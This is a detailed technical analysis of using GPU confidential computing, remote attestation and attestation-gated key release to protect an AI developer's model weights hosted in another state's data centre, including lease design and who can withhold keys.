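NVIDIA expects this method to be faster because it skips the staging buffer, but the VM must trust the GPU more. With a staging buffer, the CPU confines the GPU to shared memory, which limits what a malicious or faulty GPU can read.

NVIDIA calls Blackwell the industry's first GPU capable of TEE-I/O and says the host must also support it. That claim is about the chip and doesn't establish that a working server exists. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe TEE-I/O as an available alternative in one part of their white paper and a future one in another. Gu and colleagues could not use TEE-I/O on their H100 server.

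In their June 2026 paper, Asad and Grunseid still found staging buffers on their Blackwell server, which had recent Intel Xeon 6767P processors. When they moved 8.25 gibibytes (GiB, about 1.07 GB each) from a GPU to the VM, the calls they recorded to OpenSSL's decryption code covered 8.44 GiB, slightly more than the whole transfer. This is direct evidence that NVIDIA's closed CUDA software encrypts bulk copies, which helps with a question that Gu and colleagues left open. The trace covered data leaving the GPU, whereas weights travel the other way during loading. On the evidence so far, state B should plan for staging buffers even if it buys hardware that vendors describe as TEE-I/O capable.

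### Models that need more than one server

A server with eight B200s has about 1,460 GB of usable GPU memory, and one with eight H100s has 640 GB. State B's model fits on either server, and the ministries could serve more users by buying more servers and putting a complete copy on each. A model with two trillion one-byte parameters would not fit on either, so it would have to be split across servers, and its partial results would have to cross the network between them.

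Ordinary clusters often move partial results between servers using GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory without going through the CPU. NVIDIA lists it as incompatible with confidential mode. Without it, the first GPU would have to encrypt the result and send it to a staging buffer, and the VM would decrypt it and encrypt it again for the network. The second server would then decrypt it, encrypt it for its own GPU and send it on. The data would go through three rounds of encryption and decryption, while an unprotected cluster might need none.

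Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, which they called structurally harder under confidential computing. They note that the problem also affects setups in which some servers process the prompts and others write the answers. According to the machine-written summary at the top of NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, Confidential Containers do not cover network security outside the protected hardware. The weights owner would have to supply the network encryption. Each server would also have to check the others before sending them anything, because encrypting the connection does not protect the data if the receiving machine is compromised.

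### A whole rack as one protected machine

Another way to run a larger model is to connect more GPUs by NVLink. According to NVIDIA's documentation, one NVLink domain could connect at most eight GPUs before the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. But the confidential modes in Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper require an Intel or AMD processor, so they don't cover that rack, which uses NVIDIA's own Grace processor.

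NVIDIA says the successor system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, will be protected as a whole. VentureBeat reported that it encrypts every bus, including all NVLink connections, and NVIDIA describes it as the first rack-scale trusted execution environment. NVIDIA's product page *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single security domain that protects the GPUs' execution, memory and register states. If this works as described, a model too large for eight GPUs could run in one protected environment without sending partial results over an ordinary network.

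The product page doesn't explain how the 72 GPUs agree on keys, whether "memory" protection means encrypting the contents, or when customers can use the mode. HotHardware reported in August 2026, in *NVIDIA’s AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars*, that Vera Rubin had begun shipping, but that doesn't establish that the confidential mode works on the delivered racks. The B200 gives reason for caution, because its release notes still limited customers to one GPU per VM when NVIDIA was already describing eight.

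The rack would also remove the need to trust Intel or AMD, because NVIDIA designs both its CPUs and its GPUs. The two parties would have fewer firms to trust, but the host state would depend more heavily on NVIDIA. Governments are already interested in the hardware. NVIDIA says it is working with Noetra Corp. on a Japanese national AI project with 27,500 Rubin GPUs, which would fill about 380 such racks. The announcement is about computing capacity and doesn't establish that Japan will host foreign models in confidential mode.

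The table compares the options, with "staging buffer" meaning that software encrypts the traffic between the CPU and GPU.

| Generation and mode | GPUs in one protected environment | CPU–GPU link | GPU–GPU links | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | 1 | Encrypted, staging buffer | Not used | Generally available |
| Hopper, protected PCIe | 8 | Encrypted, staging buffer | Plaintext | Generally available since driver 570 |
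| Blackwell B200, single GPU | 1 | Encrypted, staging buffer | Not used | Generally available since August 2025 |
| Blackwell HGX B200 and B300 | Up to 8 | Encrypted, staging buffer | Encrypted | NVIDIA lists support; Asad and Grunseid ran it on B200s in 2026 |
| Blackwell with TEE-I/O | Up to 8 | Encrypted in hardware, no staging buffer | Encrypted | Chip is capable; absent from the August 2025 release notes |
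| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Encrypted, according to VentureBeat | Encrypted, according to VentureBeat | Hardware shipping; no date for the confidential mode on NVIDIA's product page |

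## How a remote party checks the machine

These modes protect the weights only if the GPU is genuine, runs the right firmware and has the mode switched on. The developer in state A can't inspect a server in state B's building, so it relies on remote attestation, in which the GPU and the CPU each provide a signed report.

The reports depend on digital signatures. A signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that a message came from the signer and hasn't changed since. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular chip, company or service.

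### From a key in the silicon to a signed report

The factory burns a unique private key, the Device Identity Key, into fuses inside each H100. According to Gu and colleagues, nobody can change this key afterwards, and only SEC2, the GPU's Secure Processor, can access it.

The GPU signs its reports with a different key, the Attestation Key, which it derives as it starts up:

Attestation Key = f(fused secret, firmware measurements)

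A measurement is a hash of a piece of firmware. The GPU derives a key pair by mixing the measurement with a secret that never leaves the chip, so if the firmware changes, the keys change too. The GPU then uses its Device Identity Key to sign a certificate for the derived public key, which links its reports to one chip and one set of firmware.

The software that checks a report, known as a verifier, needs a chain of five certificates to connect the Attestation Key to NVIDIA:

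| Certificate | Signer | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The GPU's Device Identity Key | GPU |
| Device Identity | NVIDIA's provisioner authority | GPU |
| Provisioner | NVIDIA's authority for that GPU model | Driver |
| Model | NVIDIA's root authority | Driver |
| Root | Itself | Verifier's own copy |

The driver also supplies a root certificate, but the verifier discards it because a tampered-with driver could supply a false root and a matching false certificate chain. The scheme still depends on NVIDIA keeping its signing keys safe, because anyone who obtained the provisioner's private key could certify a fake GPU as real.

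A host could still replay a genuine report that it recorded before altering the machine. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, a random number used only once, and the GPU includes it in the report before signing it. The nonce is 32 bytes long in the format that Intel (2026) documents for NVIDIA's GPUs.

The report contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash of one component and a description of its type and size. A separate block gives the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card. NVIDIA says the measurements cover fixed hardware settings, firmware, the hardware's state after start-up, settings that change while the chip runs, and the microcode (small programs for the GPU's internal processors) that the driver loads.

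### Revocation and reference values

A certificate may become unsafe after NVIDIA issues it, for instance because a key has leaked. The verifier therefore queries NVIDIA's certificate-status service about each certificate in the chain, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The service returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The sample answer in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* is valid for one day, so a verifier that enforces that limit has to query again the next day. NVIDIA can also place a certificate on hold, in which case the GPU attestation result includes a warning, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which defines the result's fields.

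The verifier now has authentic hashes and needs approved values to compare them with. NVIDIA generates these reference values when it builds each driver and VBIOS, and publishes them in signed files called reference integrity manifests. The verifier reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the report, downloads the manifest for each, and checks the manifests' signatures through a separate certificate chain. It also checks that the two manifests don't both set a value for the same record.

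If m_i is the hash in record i and A_i is the set of values that the manifests allow for it, the GPU passes when

m_i ∈ A_i for every record i that the manifests cover.

The check fails if any value doesn't match. A full match shows that NVIDIA approved this firmware at some point, but not that the firmware is recent. The manifest service carries many versions, and a wiki page of the IETF, an internet standards body, gives driver 535.104.05, far older than the 590 series, as one of the entries. The weights owner therefore has to set its own minimum version or depend on NVIDIA to revoke the manifests of versions with known flaws.

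Manifests also expire. In Intel's published sample result for Blackwell GPUs, the certificates for the driver and VBIOS manifests expire in December and October 2027 respectively, while the GPU's own certificates last until 31 December 9999. If the sample is typical, a server that restarts in 2029 will need newly signed manifests or a verifier that accepts expired ones.

The phrase "driver manifest" is misleading. In the NVIDIA forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reported that the check still passed after they loaded a modified NVIDIA kernel driver. A reply explained that the GPU measures the firmware the driver loads onto it, and that NVIDIA's attestation doesn't check the kernel driver directly. This is a serious gap for a weights owner because the driver holds the session keys. The owner can detect a changed driver only through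 the CPU's report.

### The CPU's report

Intel TDX produces its report in several steps:

1. The confidential VM asks the TDX module, the Intel software that isolates such VMs, for a local report. It includes a hash of the module, a hash of the VM's initial memory (mainly its start-up firmware), four registers that record what loads afterwards, and 64 bytes that the VM can fill as it likes.
2. Only software on the same machine can check a local report. The VM therefore passes it to a quoting enclave, a small Intel program in a protected area outside the VM, which signs it and so turns it into a "quote" that a distant party can check.
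3. Another Intel enclave certifies the quoting enclave's key with a key specific to that processor. Intel's certificates link the processor's key to Intel's root.
4. The verifier obtains the certificates, the revocation lists and a list of current firmware versions from Intel. It checks the signatures and compares the hashes with reference values.

The four registers work like append-only logs. When a component loads, the TDX module replaces the register's value R with H(R ‖ d), where d is the component's hash, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. Software can add an entry, but it can't restore an earlier value without restarting the VM. If the weights owner builds the VM image itself, it can calculate the expected values in advance, including those that cover the driver. It can't do this for the GPU, where NVIDIA supplies all the reference values.

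On AMD machines, a security processor on the chip signs the report, so the design needs no quoting enclave. The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) describes a signature, made with a key rooted in the chip's hardware, that covers both the measurement of what the VM loaded at launch and data the VM chooses. The VM's owner can also attach an Identity Block, which commits in advance to the launch measurement the owner expects.

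In a public cloud, some of the evidence comes from the cloud company instead of the chipmaker. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, AMD's security processor and Intel's TDX module report on the hardware and firmware, but a virtual security chip that Google manages in software reports on the boot loader and kernel. Eisoldt, Galanou and colleagues (2026), in *A Cloudy View on Trust Relationships of CVMs*, found that the major cloud providers keep control of critical parts of the trusted software and in some cases intervene in attestation. They argue that this contradicts the providers' claims, since confidential computing is supposed to remove the need to trust the provider. The same problem arises if a state-owned cloud company in state B supplies the VM's firmware, so the owner of the weights would want to supply that firmware instead.

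### Who compares the reports

A verifier can run in the VM, at NVIDIA or at Intel. Each choice requires different trust.

The local option runs NVIDIA's verifier inside the confidential VM. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes it as a balance between local control and cloud support, because the comparison happens on the machine while the manifests and certificate status still come from NVIDIA. The weights owner has to trust the VM to run the verifier correctly, so the owner needs a sound CPU report first. A machine without internet access can't complete this check.

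The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) moves the comparison to NVIDIA's cloud. The VM sends the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA, which checks it and returns a signed token containing the result. NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* ranks this option highest. The ranking has some basis, since a compromised VM can't tamper with a comparison that takes place elsewhere. NVIDIA also runs the service in an attested enclave. The owner already relies on NVIDIA's keys and reference values, so accepting its verdict adds little new trust. However, the check now depends on an online service being available. NRAS covers only the GPU, so the owner still has to check the CPU's report separately.

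Intel Trust Authority, an online service run by Intel, checks the TDX quote, forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service, and combines the two results in one signed token. One request can cover up to eight GPUs, enough for state B's server. If NVIDIA's service is down or too slow, Intel issues no token. Customers can avoid that by using a local GPU verifier with Intel's service, but the verifier still needs NVIDIA's manifests and certificate status.

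| Option | Who checks the GPU report | Who checks the CPU report | NVIDIA services needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier in the VM | Software in the VM | The owner, separately | Manifests, certificate status |
| NVIDIA's remote service | NVIDIA | The owner, separately | Remote service, manifests, certificate status |
| Intel Trust Authority | NVIDIA | Intel | Remote service, manifests, certificate status |
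| Intel Trust Authority with local GPU verifier | A local component of Intel's service | Intel | Manifests, certificate status |

All four options need NVIDIA's manifests and certificate status. An owner can run its own verifier with Trustee, open-source software that checks evidence and releases secrets. According to NVIDIA's instructions, however, Trustee also sends GPU evidence to NRAS by default. For sites with no outside connection, NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, which stores manifests and certificate-status data on the customer's premises and requires an agreement with NVIDIA. The page doesn't explain how often the stored data needs refreshing, which matters to a state that wants to run for years without NVIDIA's help.

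NVIDIA also requires a commercial licence to use the standard services in a paid product. Under terms last changed in January 2025, it provides the free version "AS-IS" and without enterprise support (NVIDIA, 2025). NVIDIA collects the IP address and the GPU's unique identity with each query to these services, so State B would be giving a foreign company some record of which GPUs it runs and when it checks them.

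### A trial on Google Cloud

CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) is one of the few outside evaluations of the whole procedure. CENSUS, a security firm in Athens, used Google's private preview of machines with Intel TDX and H100 GPUs. It tried to check both the CPU and the GPU with Intel Trust Authority, but the combined check didn't work on Google Cloud because of compatibility problems, so the firm joined the two checks by hand.

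A server program in the confidential VM created its own certificate, then put the certificate's hash and a nonce from the client into the 64 free bytes of the TDX quote. The client checked the quote against Intel's root and compared the measurements. It then opened an encrypted connection and confirmed that the server was using the same certificate, so the client knew it was talking to the VM that had produced the quote. Over this connection, the server ran the GPU check and returned NVIDIA's token. The client uploaded its workload only after validating the token.

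The server program chose the nonce for the GPU, so the client had to rely on the VM's software to ensure that the GPU report was fresh. That is reasonable if the VM's measurements are correct, but it makes the GPU check depend on the CPU check.

The signatures and certificates worked as expected. The reference values for the VM were harder to confirm. CENSUS reproduced the measurement of one boot register exactly but didn't attempt another, which varies more. It could reproduce the measurement of the VM's start-up firmware with a Google tool, but Google doesn't publish the firmware's source code. It rebuilt Intel's quoting enclave from source and got a matching hash, but found no way to do the same for the TDX module, so a client can confirm that the module is the one Intel lists without being able to confirm what it does.

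CENSUS also concluded that Intel can derive the private key that certifies each processor's quotes. Intel could then alter a quote and sign it again, and the certificate chain would still be valid. CENSUS called this malicious and unlikely, and presented no evidence that Intel has done it. This may be a minor worry for an owner in the United States, but owners elsewhere face the same risk, and a host state can't rule it out either.

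CENSUS found a bug while testing Intel's service and advises clients to compare the token with the original quote instead of trusting the verdict alone. It also found that the GPU must enter a "ready" state after each restart before it accepts work, but the attestation report doesn't show this state. Asad and Grunseid write that the GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds. According to Gu and colleagues, the driver negotiates those keys earlier, and the VM's user decides whether to make the GPU ready after a successful check. If they are right, the VM's software is what blocks work until attestation succeeds, so an owner should check that software instead of assuming the GPU will refuse.

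The trial tested an early version on one cloud, and CENSUS didn't try to break into it. Intel's June 2026 documentation describes the combined check on customers' own servers and some clouds, so the compatibility problem may be gone. The limits on reproducing Intel's and Google's software are less likely to have changed on their own.

### Tying the GPU to the right VM

The GPU and the CPU sign their reports separately, and the owner of the weights needs to know that both came from the same machine. Ars Technica reported in October 2025 that NVIDIA's GPU reports aren't bound to the VM that uses the GPU (*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*).

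The nonce doesn't prove that the report came from the server being checked, because a GPU signs whatever nonce it receives. Suppose state B's server has unprotected GPUs. It could forward the owner's nonce to a genuine B200 in confidential mode in another building, then return that GPU's report as its own. The report would be fresh and correctly signed. If the owner released the key, the weights would end up on the unprotected GPUs.

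The software in the VM normally prevents this. NVIDIA's driver opens an encrypted session with the GPU that the VM is using, and an honest verifier requests the report from that GPU. If the CPU's report shows that the VM runs the correct driver and verifier, the owner can infer that the GPU report belongs to the machine. An attacker who can forge the CPU's report could defeat this check by using a GPU report from another machine, and researchers have demonstrated such an attack.

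Several designs try to link the GPU's report to the CPU's more explicitly. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network that puts the GPU report and server details into the free field of the TDX quote. The field holds only 64 bytes, so it presumably contains a hash. This prevents anyone from swapping the GPU report after the CPU has signed the quote. It doesn't prove that the GPU is attached to the VM, because a dishonest VM could insert a report from a GPU elsewhere. *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential server clusters, also adds the GPU's evidence to a combined report and treats the CPU as the anchor for the whole check.

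The draft standard *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026) defines a combined attestation result for TDX machines with NVIDIA GPUs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. It requires the CPU, the VM and the GPUs to be cryptographically bound together before anyone releases secrets to them, so that nobody can substitute a component. The proposal covers only one cloud, and its token format can only record a binding that the hardware or software has made.

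TEE-I/O could provide a stronger link in hardware, because the VM checks the GPU's identity before the CPU gives the GPU direct access to private memory. But the remote owner would benefit only if the CPU's signed quote covered the GPU's identity or the software that checked it. *Confidential AI with GPU Acceleration*, an article on staging buffers, describes Intel's Xeon 6 processors and NVIDIA's hardware as ready for TEE-I/O in principle, but says the software isn't available yet. Asad and Grunseid still describe a TDX quote and a separate NVIDIA report for their Blackwell server, so State B's developer can't assume that choosing Blackwell over Hopper closes the gap.

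### What a valid report leaves open

NVIDIA describes GPU attestation as proof that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. The results include the GPU model, a unique identifier, the driver and VBIOS versions, whether secure boot is on, whether debugging is off, and the outcome of each check. Because the measurements cover the GPU's settings, a verifier can also reject a GPU that isn't in the approved mode.

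None of the fields identifies the program or the model that the GPU is running, which implies that the answer to a question on NVIDIA's forum, *Can H100/H200 CC attestation give us info about which specific process ran*, is no. The weights owner has to infer the program from the CPU's report. If the measured VM image can start only the owner's serving software, the GPU is presumably running that software. But most of these measurements describe what loaded at start-up, and an intruder who later exploits a flaw in the serving software may leave all of them unchanged.

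Researchers are also trying to check what runs after start-up. *WarpGuard* (2026) tracks the path a program takes on the GPU and links each piece of GPU work to the place in the CPU program that launched it, which can expose an attacker who diverts the program while it is running. According to the paper, this area is underexplored. The prototype works entirely in software and its suggested use is in embedded devices, so it isn't yet a tool for a server with eight B200s.

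The report also omits the machine's location, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out. That paper adds separate evidence of location, including network data that can expose a false claim. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to show which data centre a confidential VM runs in. The network in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* has a simpler rule that later requests for a VM must come from the same IP address as before. This makes it harder to copy an encrypted disk to another site, but it wouldn't stop a host state that controls its own network from routing traffic through the old address.

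Before state B installs the eight B200s, the developer could at least record their unique identifiers, then reject reports from any other GPU. The identifiers don't change with the owner, so if another government took over state B's data centre, the same eight GPUs would still produce valid reports.

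## How the decryption key is released, and who can withhold it

Attestation protects the weights only if release of the decryption key depends on it. In attestation-gated decryption, the weights owner has a key service send the key only to a machine whose attestation report meets a written policy. If state B's administrators already had the key, they could ignore a failed check and run the model on an unprotected server. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, part of a design guide for running proprietary models on customers' own servers, describes attestation as the point where the business agreement "becomes enforceable". That holds for the promise to the owner, but attestation doesn't help enforce the promise to the host state, because refusing to send the key is also an easy way to stop the model.

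### The protocol in seven steps

In the steps below, W is the weights, K is the key that encrypts them, and H and ‖ again stand for hashing and joining.

1. The developer encrypts W with K and ships the encrypted file to state B. K itself goes only to the key service. Anyone who steals the file gets nothing readable.
2. The developer and state B agree on a VM image, meaning everything the VM will load when it starts: firmware, operating system, GPU driver and the program that serves the model. Both inspect it and calculate the measurements it should produce, and the developer writes those values into the key service's policy. State B then can't substitute a program that copies the weights out, and the developer can't slip in one that copies prompts out.
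3. State B starts the VM. Software inside generates a fresh key pair, with a public key P and a private key S, and keeps S in the VM's private memory. The hypervisor never sees S, so it can't open the service's later reply.
4. The key service sends a nonce n. The VM puts H(P ‖ n) into the free field of the CPU's report and collects the GPUs' reports for the same request. The nonce shows that the report is new, and the hash ties it to P.
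5. The VM sends the reports and P. A verifier checks them, and the key service compares the outcome with its policy. A machine with unexpected firmware, a changed image or a GPU outside confidential mode gets no key.
6. The key service encrypts K with P, which engineers call wrapping the key, and sends the result. State B can record this message on its own network, but only the holder of S can open it.
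7. The VM unwraps K, decrypts the file, checks that nobody has altered it and loads the weights into the GPUs. Then it starts answering requests.

Tying P to the report in step 4 stops an administrator from stealing K with a report from a genuine VM. Without it, he could start the VM and send its report to the key service with his own public key. The report would pass, and the service would wrap K to his key. With the hash in the report, the service computes H from the key it received, finds that the value doesn't match the signed field, and refuses to release K.

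### Key services that exist

Microsoft sells most of this as a feature of its Azure cloud. The owner stores K in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device for keeping keys, and attaches a release policy to K. The VM's attestation token contains the VM's public key, and the HSM's service encrypts K to that key. Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* explains that the service accepts only tokens from Microsoft's own attestation service, so an owner can't substitute a verifier it trusts more. Microsoft therefore runs the machine, verifies it and holds the key.

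Whoever writes the release policy decides how strict it is. Microsoft's worked example for AMD machines requires the VM to run on a genuine SEV-SNP processor and to be a compliant Azure confidential VM. It doesn't restrict what software the VM runs, but it grants the release permission only to the identity of one VM. That may be enough for a company protecting its own data, but a developer sending weights to state B would have to add the image's measurements to the policy. The example also has no condition on GPUs. The attestation token stays valid for eight hours, so a VM could collect the key hours after passing attestation, even if something in it had changed since.

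State B keeps its server in its own building, so the open-source Trustee software suits it better. NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes Trustee as three services: one receives requests and hands out secrets, one checks hardware evidence, and one stores the approved reference values. By default, Trustee rejects any client without valid evidence from a TEE. NVIDIA's test installation ends with a refused request, which confirms that the policy is working. *Policies*, from Confidential Containers, the project that maintains Trustee, separates the rules for judging evidence from the rules for which machine gets which secret, so an owner could tighten one set without rewriting the other.

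NVIDIA warns that the configuration file in version 0.21.0 of Trustee still downloads the newest build. A developer that had reviewed 0.21.0 could therefore be running different code, unless it edited the file to identify each component by its hash.

NVIDIA's design for proprietary models puts the key service on the customer's premises. The model provider signs the image, encrypts the model, and uploads the keys and the release policy to a key store there. According to NVIDIA's product page, the voice-AI firm Deepgram, together with Fortanix, uses confidential mode to protect its model weights on regulated customers' premises. An on-premises key service would appeal to state B because its server could restart without a connection to the developer's country.

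A local key service gives the developer another machine to protect in the same building. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, notes that no HSM could yet check a VM's attestation by itself, so an ordinary program has to check the evidence and tell the HSM to release the key. NVIDIA FLARE's *HashiCorp Vault and Trustee KBS Joint Deployment Guide* describes a similar setup, in which Trustee checks the evidence and a separate product, Vault, stores the secrets. If Trustee runs on an unprotected server, state B's administrators can alter its decisions. Trustee therefore needs its own confidential VM, which in turn needs secrets after a restart. Those secrets must ultimately depend on either a key kept in the local hardware or a service that the developer runs elsewhere. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*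 leaves each deployment to decide where the key broker is located and whether it has a backup.

### What the inspected image has to do

One image has to serve two parties that don't trust each other. In *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) separate the two parties' demands into model confidentiality, which covers the weights, and input confidentiality, which covers prompts and documents.

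To protect the weights, the image has to let nothing out except the model's answers. It should have no remote login, no debugger and no way to write memory dumps to the host's disk. In Confidential Containers, the host can normally send requests to software inside the VM, such as a request to start a program. An agent policy lists the requests that the VM will accept, and NVIDIA advises attaching it so that attestation covers it too.

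An intruder who has taken over the serving program could send the weights out in the answers. Suppose state B's server writes 10,000 tokens (fragments of text) a second, at about four bytes each. If the intruder replaced every answer with pieces of the weights, sending all 400 GB at 40 kilobytes a second would take about 116 days, compared with minutes over an open line. A separate component in the image that caps output at this rate would therefore give people months to notice that the ministries' answers had turned into noise.

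To protect the prompts, users' encrypted connections should end inside the VM, and the image should send the developer nothing about their contents. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* recommends that logging of prompts and answers be off by default, and says operators need only enough information to fix breakdowns. It also gives the model provider control over which events the program emits and the platform operator control over whether to collect them. State B runs the network, so it can also block all outgoing traffic except answers and key requests. Reports and public keys aren't secret, so the VM can send key requests unencrypted, and state B can check every byte. Only the incoming reply needs encryption.

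It is less certain that state B can inspect the image. ANSSI points out that a confidential VM has to start from unencrypted code, so state B can always read the machine code it launches. But that code can be a small loader that fetches more code from encrypted storage, in which case state B would have inspected only the loader. ANSSI also notes that a VM can add memory pages after start-up that its launch measurement doesn't cover. The agreed image should therefore contain every program it will run and refuse all others, so that the encrypted file holds only numbers.

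NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the same design guide promises the model provider exclusive control of its "model weights and source code", and promises both parties that they can verify the environment. These promises are hard to reconcile. Without the source code, state B could confirm that it is running the image the developer approved and still not know what that image does with its officials' prompts. Forough and colleagues write that attestation evidence is only as useful as the checker's ability to interpret the code it identifies. A state would do better to demand the source code of everything except the weights, along with a build process that produces the same hash when the state's own engineers repeat it. Some developers will resist, because the serving program may contain valuable methods for running the model cheaply.

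At first, either side can stop the model from running, because state B chooses which image to launch and the developer chooses which image gets the key. Updates give the developer more leverage. A new GPU driver or security fix changes the image's measurements, so both sides have to inspect it again. If the developer removes the old image from the key-release policy, state B must accept the new one or lose the model the next time it needs the key.

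### Copying the model through its answers

No image can stop state B from using the answers it is entitled to receive for distillation, which means training one model to reproduce another's output. At 10,000 tokens a second, the server would produce about 26 billion tokens in 30 days, far more than most fine-tuning projects use. State B could keep the resulting model forever without any key, though it wouldn't be a copy of W and would probably be weaker on anything the collected answers didn't cover.

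A developer that serves its model over the internet can look for customers whose requests resemble data collection and close their accounts. Here the image hides the prompts from the developer, so the privacy that state B wants also prevents this detection. The image could still cap the volume of answers. It could also return only text and withhold the probabilities that the model gave to each possible next word, from which a copier could learn much more. Such measures slow distillation, but the developer still can't tell a patient copier from a busy ministry, because both use the model all day.

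### Who can refuse the key

The developer can also withhold the key without rejecting an attestation report. Microsoft's *az keyvault key*, the manual for Azure's key commands, lists a start date, an expiry date and a disabled state for each key, and separate commands to delete a key and to purge it permanently. An owner may also mark a release policy as immutable, after which nobody can change it. A host state that asked for an immutable policy would get only a weak guarantee, because immutability covers the conditions for release, and the manual still lists commands that remove or change the key itself.

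A host state also can't solve this by keeping a backup key in its own region. Azure lets customers back up a key in protected form but restore it only within the same geographical area, so a backup from the United States can't be restored in the European Union.

Whoever runs the key store or signs the verdict on the report can also withhold the key, whether or not the developer agrees. In Azure, that is Microsoft. A government with authority over the developer or the key store's operator could order them to withhold it. The conclusion of NVIDIA's design guide states that the model provider controls the encrypted model and the keys to decrypt it. Elsewhere, NVIDIA advertises frontier models running inside a customer's "own sovereign environment", which describes where the data stays but not who can stop the model.

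A breakdown can block the key just as a refusal can. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists failures that block a key, including an unavailable key store, a denial by policy, and missing or outdated reference values or revocation data. ANSSI adds that when the key provider is separate from the machine's operator, the failure of either one, or of the link between them, can stop the whole system. NVIDIA's template calls for an error message that names the key, the policy version and the requester. This would help state B tell a denial from a fault, unless the developer disguised one as the other.

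### How long each release should last

The developer can limit its risk by releasing the key as a lease. After each successful check, the model may run for L days, and then the VM must pass another check or stop.

The expiry dates in existing key services limit only when the service will hand out a key. Microsoft's sample key, for example, can be released for 365 days. Once the weights are in the GPUs' memory, the model runs without K, so an expired key has no effect until the next restart. The image itself therefore has to contain a timer that stops the model and erases both K and the weights. State B's engineers will find this timer when they inspect the image, as they should.

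Suppose the VM renews the lease every r days and the developer starts refusing c days after the last renewal. The model then runs for another

L − c days, with c between 0 and r.

Under a 90-day lease, state B could have anywhere from 90 days of access left to none if the VM waits until the last moment to renew (r = L). If the VM renews daily, state B always has at least 89 days left. Early renewal doesn't lengthen the developer's longest wait to withdraw access, which is L either way. But no renewal schedule can give state B more than L days, so protecting it for longer requires a longer lease, which lengthens the developer's longest wait by the same amount.

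If a key is valid for only one day (L = 1 day), the developer keeps close control, but a key service failure on Friday evening can leave hospitals without the model on Saturday. A public holiday or a cut cable can have the same effect. If L is 90 days, state B has time to repair a link, argue its case or move its ministries to another model, but it may also keep using the model for up to three months after a dispute with the developer.

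A long lease adds little risk that state B will steal the weights, because the timer runs inside the protected VM and binds state B only while the protection holds. If state B's engineers could read protected memory, they would take the weights on the first day, even under a one-day lease. A short lease mainly gives the developer control over use, since it can refuse to renew if state B uses the model for surveillance. It also gives the developer some leverage over maintenance, because it can withhold renewal until state B installs a fix for a newly published flaw. That helps against outsiders and careless operators, but does little against a host that intends to exploit the flaw itself.

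### Restarts and clocks

A restart wipes the VM's memory, including K. Azure attests each confidential VM again at every boot before releasing its disk keys. A single wrong command can force a restart, which would end the service if the key holder were refusing to release K again. Google Cloud warns customers not to restart the background program that keeps the GPU driver loaded, since this can break the secure connection and require a reboot. According to NVIDIA, clearing the GPU's "ready" setting after attestation stops the driver from loading, and only a reset of the whole VM fixes it.

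Restarts therefore shorten the lease in practice. If K lives only in memory and unplanned restarts come at random, T days apart on average, the expected survival after the last renewal is

T × (1 − e^(−L/T)) days.

The values of T below are illustrative.

| | L = 1 day | L = 90 days | No expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest refusal state B can survive | 1 day | 90 days | Until the next restart |
| Longest wait for the developer to withdraw access | 1 day | 90 days | Until the next restart, with no limit |
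| Average survival, one restart every 30 days | About 1 day | About 29 days | 30 days |
| Average survival, one restart a year | About 1 day | About 80 days | 365 days |

If a server fails once a month on average, a 90-day lease is worth almost as much as one without expiry, because only about one such lease in twenty would last the full 90 days. State B would gain more from better power supplies than from a longer L. The arrangement in the last column is bad for both sides, since the developer can't force a restart and state B can't rule one out.

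State B could protect itself against losing K by keeping a copy in a second confidential VM, on a cheap server without GPUs in another city. That VM would also hold the remaining lease, and a restarted server would send its report there instead of to the developer. State B would then lose K only if both VMs failed at the same time. The developer would also have to approve the second VM's image, and would have one more machine in state B to worry about.

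ANSSI describes another option, in which the VM uses the TEE hardware to store K on disk in a form that only the same processor can decrypt. The VM can then restart without a key service, but if the processor fails, the stored key is lost. Enforcing an expiry date on a key stored this way is difficult.

A VM normally gets the date from the hypervisor or the network, and state B controls both. Intel TDX and recent AMD processors can give the VM a counter that the hypervisor can't alter, but it measures only elapsed time, not the date. That is enough to enforce a lease held in memory. The VM records the counter's value t₀ when it sends its request and stops at t₀ + L. The developer approves the request after t₀, so the lease can't outlast the approval by more than L days. If the VM started counting when the reply arrived, state B could extend the lease by a month by holding the approval back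 for a month.

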